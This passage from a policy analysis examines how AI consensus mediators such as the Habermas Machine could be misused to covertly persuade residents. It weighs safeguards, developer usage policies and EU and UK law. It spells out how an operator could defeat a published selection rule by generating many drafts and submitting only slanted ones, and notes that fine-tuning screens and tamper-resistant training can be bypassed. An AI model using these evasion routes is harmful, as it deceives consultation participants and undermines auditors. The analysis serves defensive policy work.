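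The mediator's apparent neutrality might be more useful to an operator than participants' opinions, since knowing people's reasons in advance adds little to persuasion. In the 2024 experiments, outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than human mediators' to represent the writer's own opinion. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected what the rest of their group had originally thought. An operator who slanted a widely endorsed statement might therefore influence people who would have resisted an open appeal.

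That is a reason for concern but not proof. Participants may have endorsed the statement because they were already moving toward the group, and the researchers did not vary endorsement to test this. They also measured movement toward other participants' views, not a sponsor's. The charity experiments showed that a facilitator can shift a decision without making people less satisfied, though nobody had chosen the direction of the shift.

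An operator who ran the same consultation with a prompted general model would have the same audience and seem about as neutral. In this case, most of the added risk comes from running a trusted consultation, and comparatively little comes from the consensus model's training.

### Safeguards against new prompts, rules and weights

The table shows whether each safeguard would hinder a new prompt, a new selection rule or new weights.

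| Safeguard | What it hinders | What it leaves open | Effect on mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained honesty | New prompts that ask for falsehoods | Accurate one-sided messages; fine-tuning that weakens honesty | Mostly helpful, if the model still reports opinions it thinks mistaken |
| Fixed and published selection rule | A new rule, if outsiders can check which one is running | New prompts, a different reward model, removal of unwanted drafts | Easier to trust, but harder to adapt to a particular group |
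| Withholding the reward model | Ready-made selection by outsiders | Training a replacement on public data; anything the operator does | Harder for outsiders to check for bias |
| Deleting opinion data | Later tailoring, and training on residents' words | Persuasion during the consultation; models already trained on the data | Harder to investigate complaints or reopen a question |
| Screening of hosted fine-tuning | New weights on a developer's service | Prompting, reranking and open-weight models | May block honest projects on political topics |
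| Tamper-resistant training | New weights on a downloaded model | Prompting, reranking and persistent fine-tuning | Small if narrow, but may obstruct useful fine-tuning |
| Filtering of training data | Relearning a skill that the model never acquired | Material supplied in a prompt; models trained without the filter | Probably severe, because mediators need to understand arguments |

None of these safeguards would stop someone from asking a general model for an accurate, one-sided leaflet. Trained honesty would be most useful on a hosted service, because a persuader who can fine-tune the model can easily weaken that training.

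#### Checking the selection rule

Publishing the selection rule is the safeguard that best fits a consensus model. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the step that combines people's predicted rankings a "transparent lever" for deciding how much weight different perspectives receive. This step is short and exact, so an outsider who had the rankings could repeat the count, whereas nobody can check a drafting model's fairness by reading its parameters.

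But an operator could follow the published voting rule and still cheat. If one draft in ten leans toward the sponsor's position, the operator could generate 160 drafts and enter only the 16 that lean that way in the simulated election. The voting rule would then pick the most acceptable of those 16. The operator could also replace the reward model with one that predicts changes of belief, without changing the voting rule.

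To prevent this, an operator would have to publish the number of drafts, keep all of them and let an independent auditor see the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the reward model's predictions during the deliberation so they can correct mistakes. A resident who found that the system had wrongly predicted strong support for the sponsor's draft could object before the count.

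The HABERMOLT website already works partly in the open, since Low and colleagues let users correct or withdraw what their agents write. This protects only users who check, and few seem to. The same openness also lets a persuader who joins as an ordinary user enter a slanted statement, although it would still have to win the ranking.

In the 2022 study, switching between three reasonable rules made no reliable difference, so the evidence that a fixed rule would prevent much persuasion is weak. Fixing the rule matters more against an extreme change, such as counting only undecided residents, but no published experiment has tested such a change.

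A fixed rule also restricts honest operators, who may have good reason to give a minority more weight on some questions. They could still change the rule if they announced the change before people submitted their opinions.

#### Controlling models and data

Withholding the Habermas Machine's reward model achieves little while its training data are public. It makes more sense to withhold data on persuasion, as the UK AI Security Institute's policy did for most transcripts from the expert-persuader experiments. Restricting the Habermas Machine's deliberation data in the same way would make independent research on mediation harder, and would deprive persuaders of much less than withholding persuasion data does.

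Deleting residents' opinions protects their privacy more than it prevents persuasion, because a campaign could do almost as well without them. The case for deletion is stronger if the operator could use the opinions to decide whom to contact, or to build a record of each person over several consultations. An operator could keep the opinions until the result was final and any complaints were settled, then delete them, along with any model trained on them that it no longer needed.

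Screening by a hosted service can work, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task, yet Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict changes in political belief. Their project's links to the UK government may have made a difference. Such training might also pass a screen because a reward model learns to produce a score, not campaign messages, so its training data need not look like propaganda.

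A screen strict enough to catch every political reward model would also catch the ones that mediators use. Persuaders' and mediators' data contain the same questions about taxes and immigration, and only the label differs. To tell the models apart, a developer would have to ask customers what each score measures and check some examples.

The available defences for open-weight models have a poor record or don't suit the problem. Some tamper-resistant training was easy to undo. Filtering training data worked better for dangerous biology, but a consensus model needs political argument in its training data. It has to recognise a good reason, see which objection it answers and put it in words an opponent will accept. A filter that removed those abilities would make the model useless for mediation as well as persuasion.

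### Developers' policies on persuasion

Developers can forbid persuasion that technical safeguards do not prevent. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, narrowed its restrictions in September 2025. Its revised policy prohibits political uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve targeting voters.

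Under OpenAI's wording, even an accurate leaflet for the speed-limit campaign could break the rules, because it is campaign material. Anthropic's policy would probably permit the leaflet but not the use of residents' data to decide which voters receive which version. Neither policy has to restrict a mediator that reports opinions without promoting a side, but an operator who secretly biased the mediator's statements would conflict with both.

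The hosted models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested never refused to persuade. Without such refusals, a company can enforce its usage policy only by noticing what a customer is doing and acting on it. The policy doesn't apply to someone running another developer's open-weight model, though that model's licence may restrict its use.

Some developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which apply to a model before anyone has misused it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI, however, had removed persuasion from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks that April, and left the risk to its usage policies and other measures. A consensus model that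 added a point to an existing chatbot's effect would be unlikely to cross a threshold for severe harm.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

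An accurate leaflet that openly argues for lower speed limits would not meet these conditions. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. An operator who presented a sponsor's message as the residents' own view would come closer to breaking the law, because the method is deceptive. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which would be hard in a dispute about speed limits.

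The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. It exempts systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. High-risk status does not forbid the use, but it brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, which start to apply later than the ban. A council consultation with no vote attached would probably fall outside this category.

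The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising addresses the misuse of residents' opinions more directly. It has applied in full since October 2025 and covers messages designed to influence legislation or regulation as well as elections. Political adverts must carry a label and the name of whoever paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target people with these adverts online only if they collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids targeting based on profiles built from especially sensitive data, including political opinions.

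A campaign therefore couldn't lawfully buy the opinions from a consultation and use them to choose which residents see which online advert. Consent to take part in the consultation would not count as consent to political advertising, and the campaign could not use a profile of someone's political opinions for targeting even with consent. The targeting rules would not stop the campaign from using the same opinions to find one good message and show it to everyone, though data protection law might. Official information from a public authority is exempt unless it is designed to influence a vote or a decision on legislation or regulation.

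These rules apply to adverts aimed at people in the EU, so they would not cover the consultations in Washington or Camden. British data protection law gives political opinions special protection, which would limit what Camden could do with any that residents disclosed. But it does not regulate whether a consensus statement leans toward the council's preferred answer.
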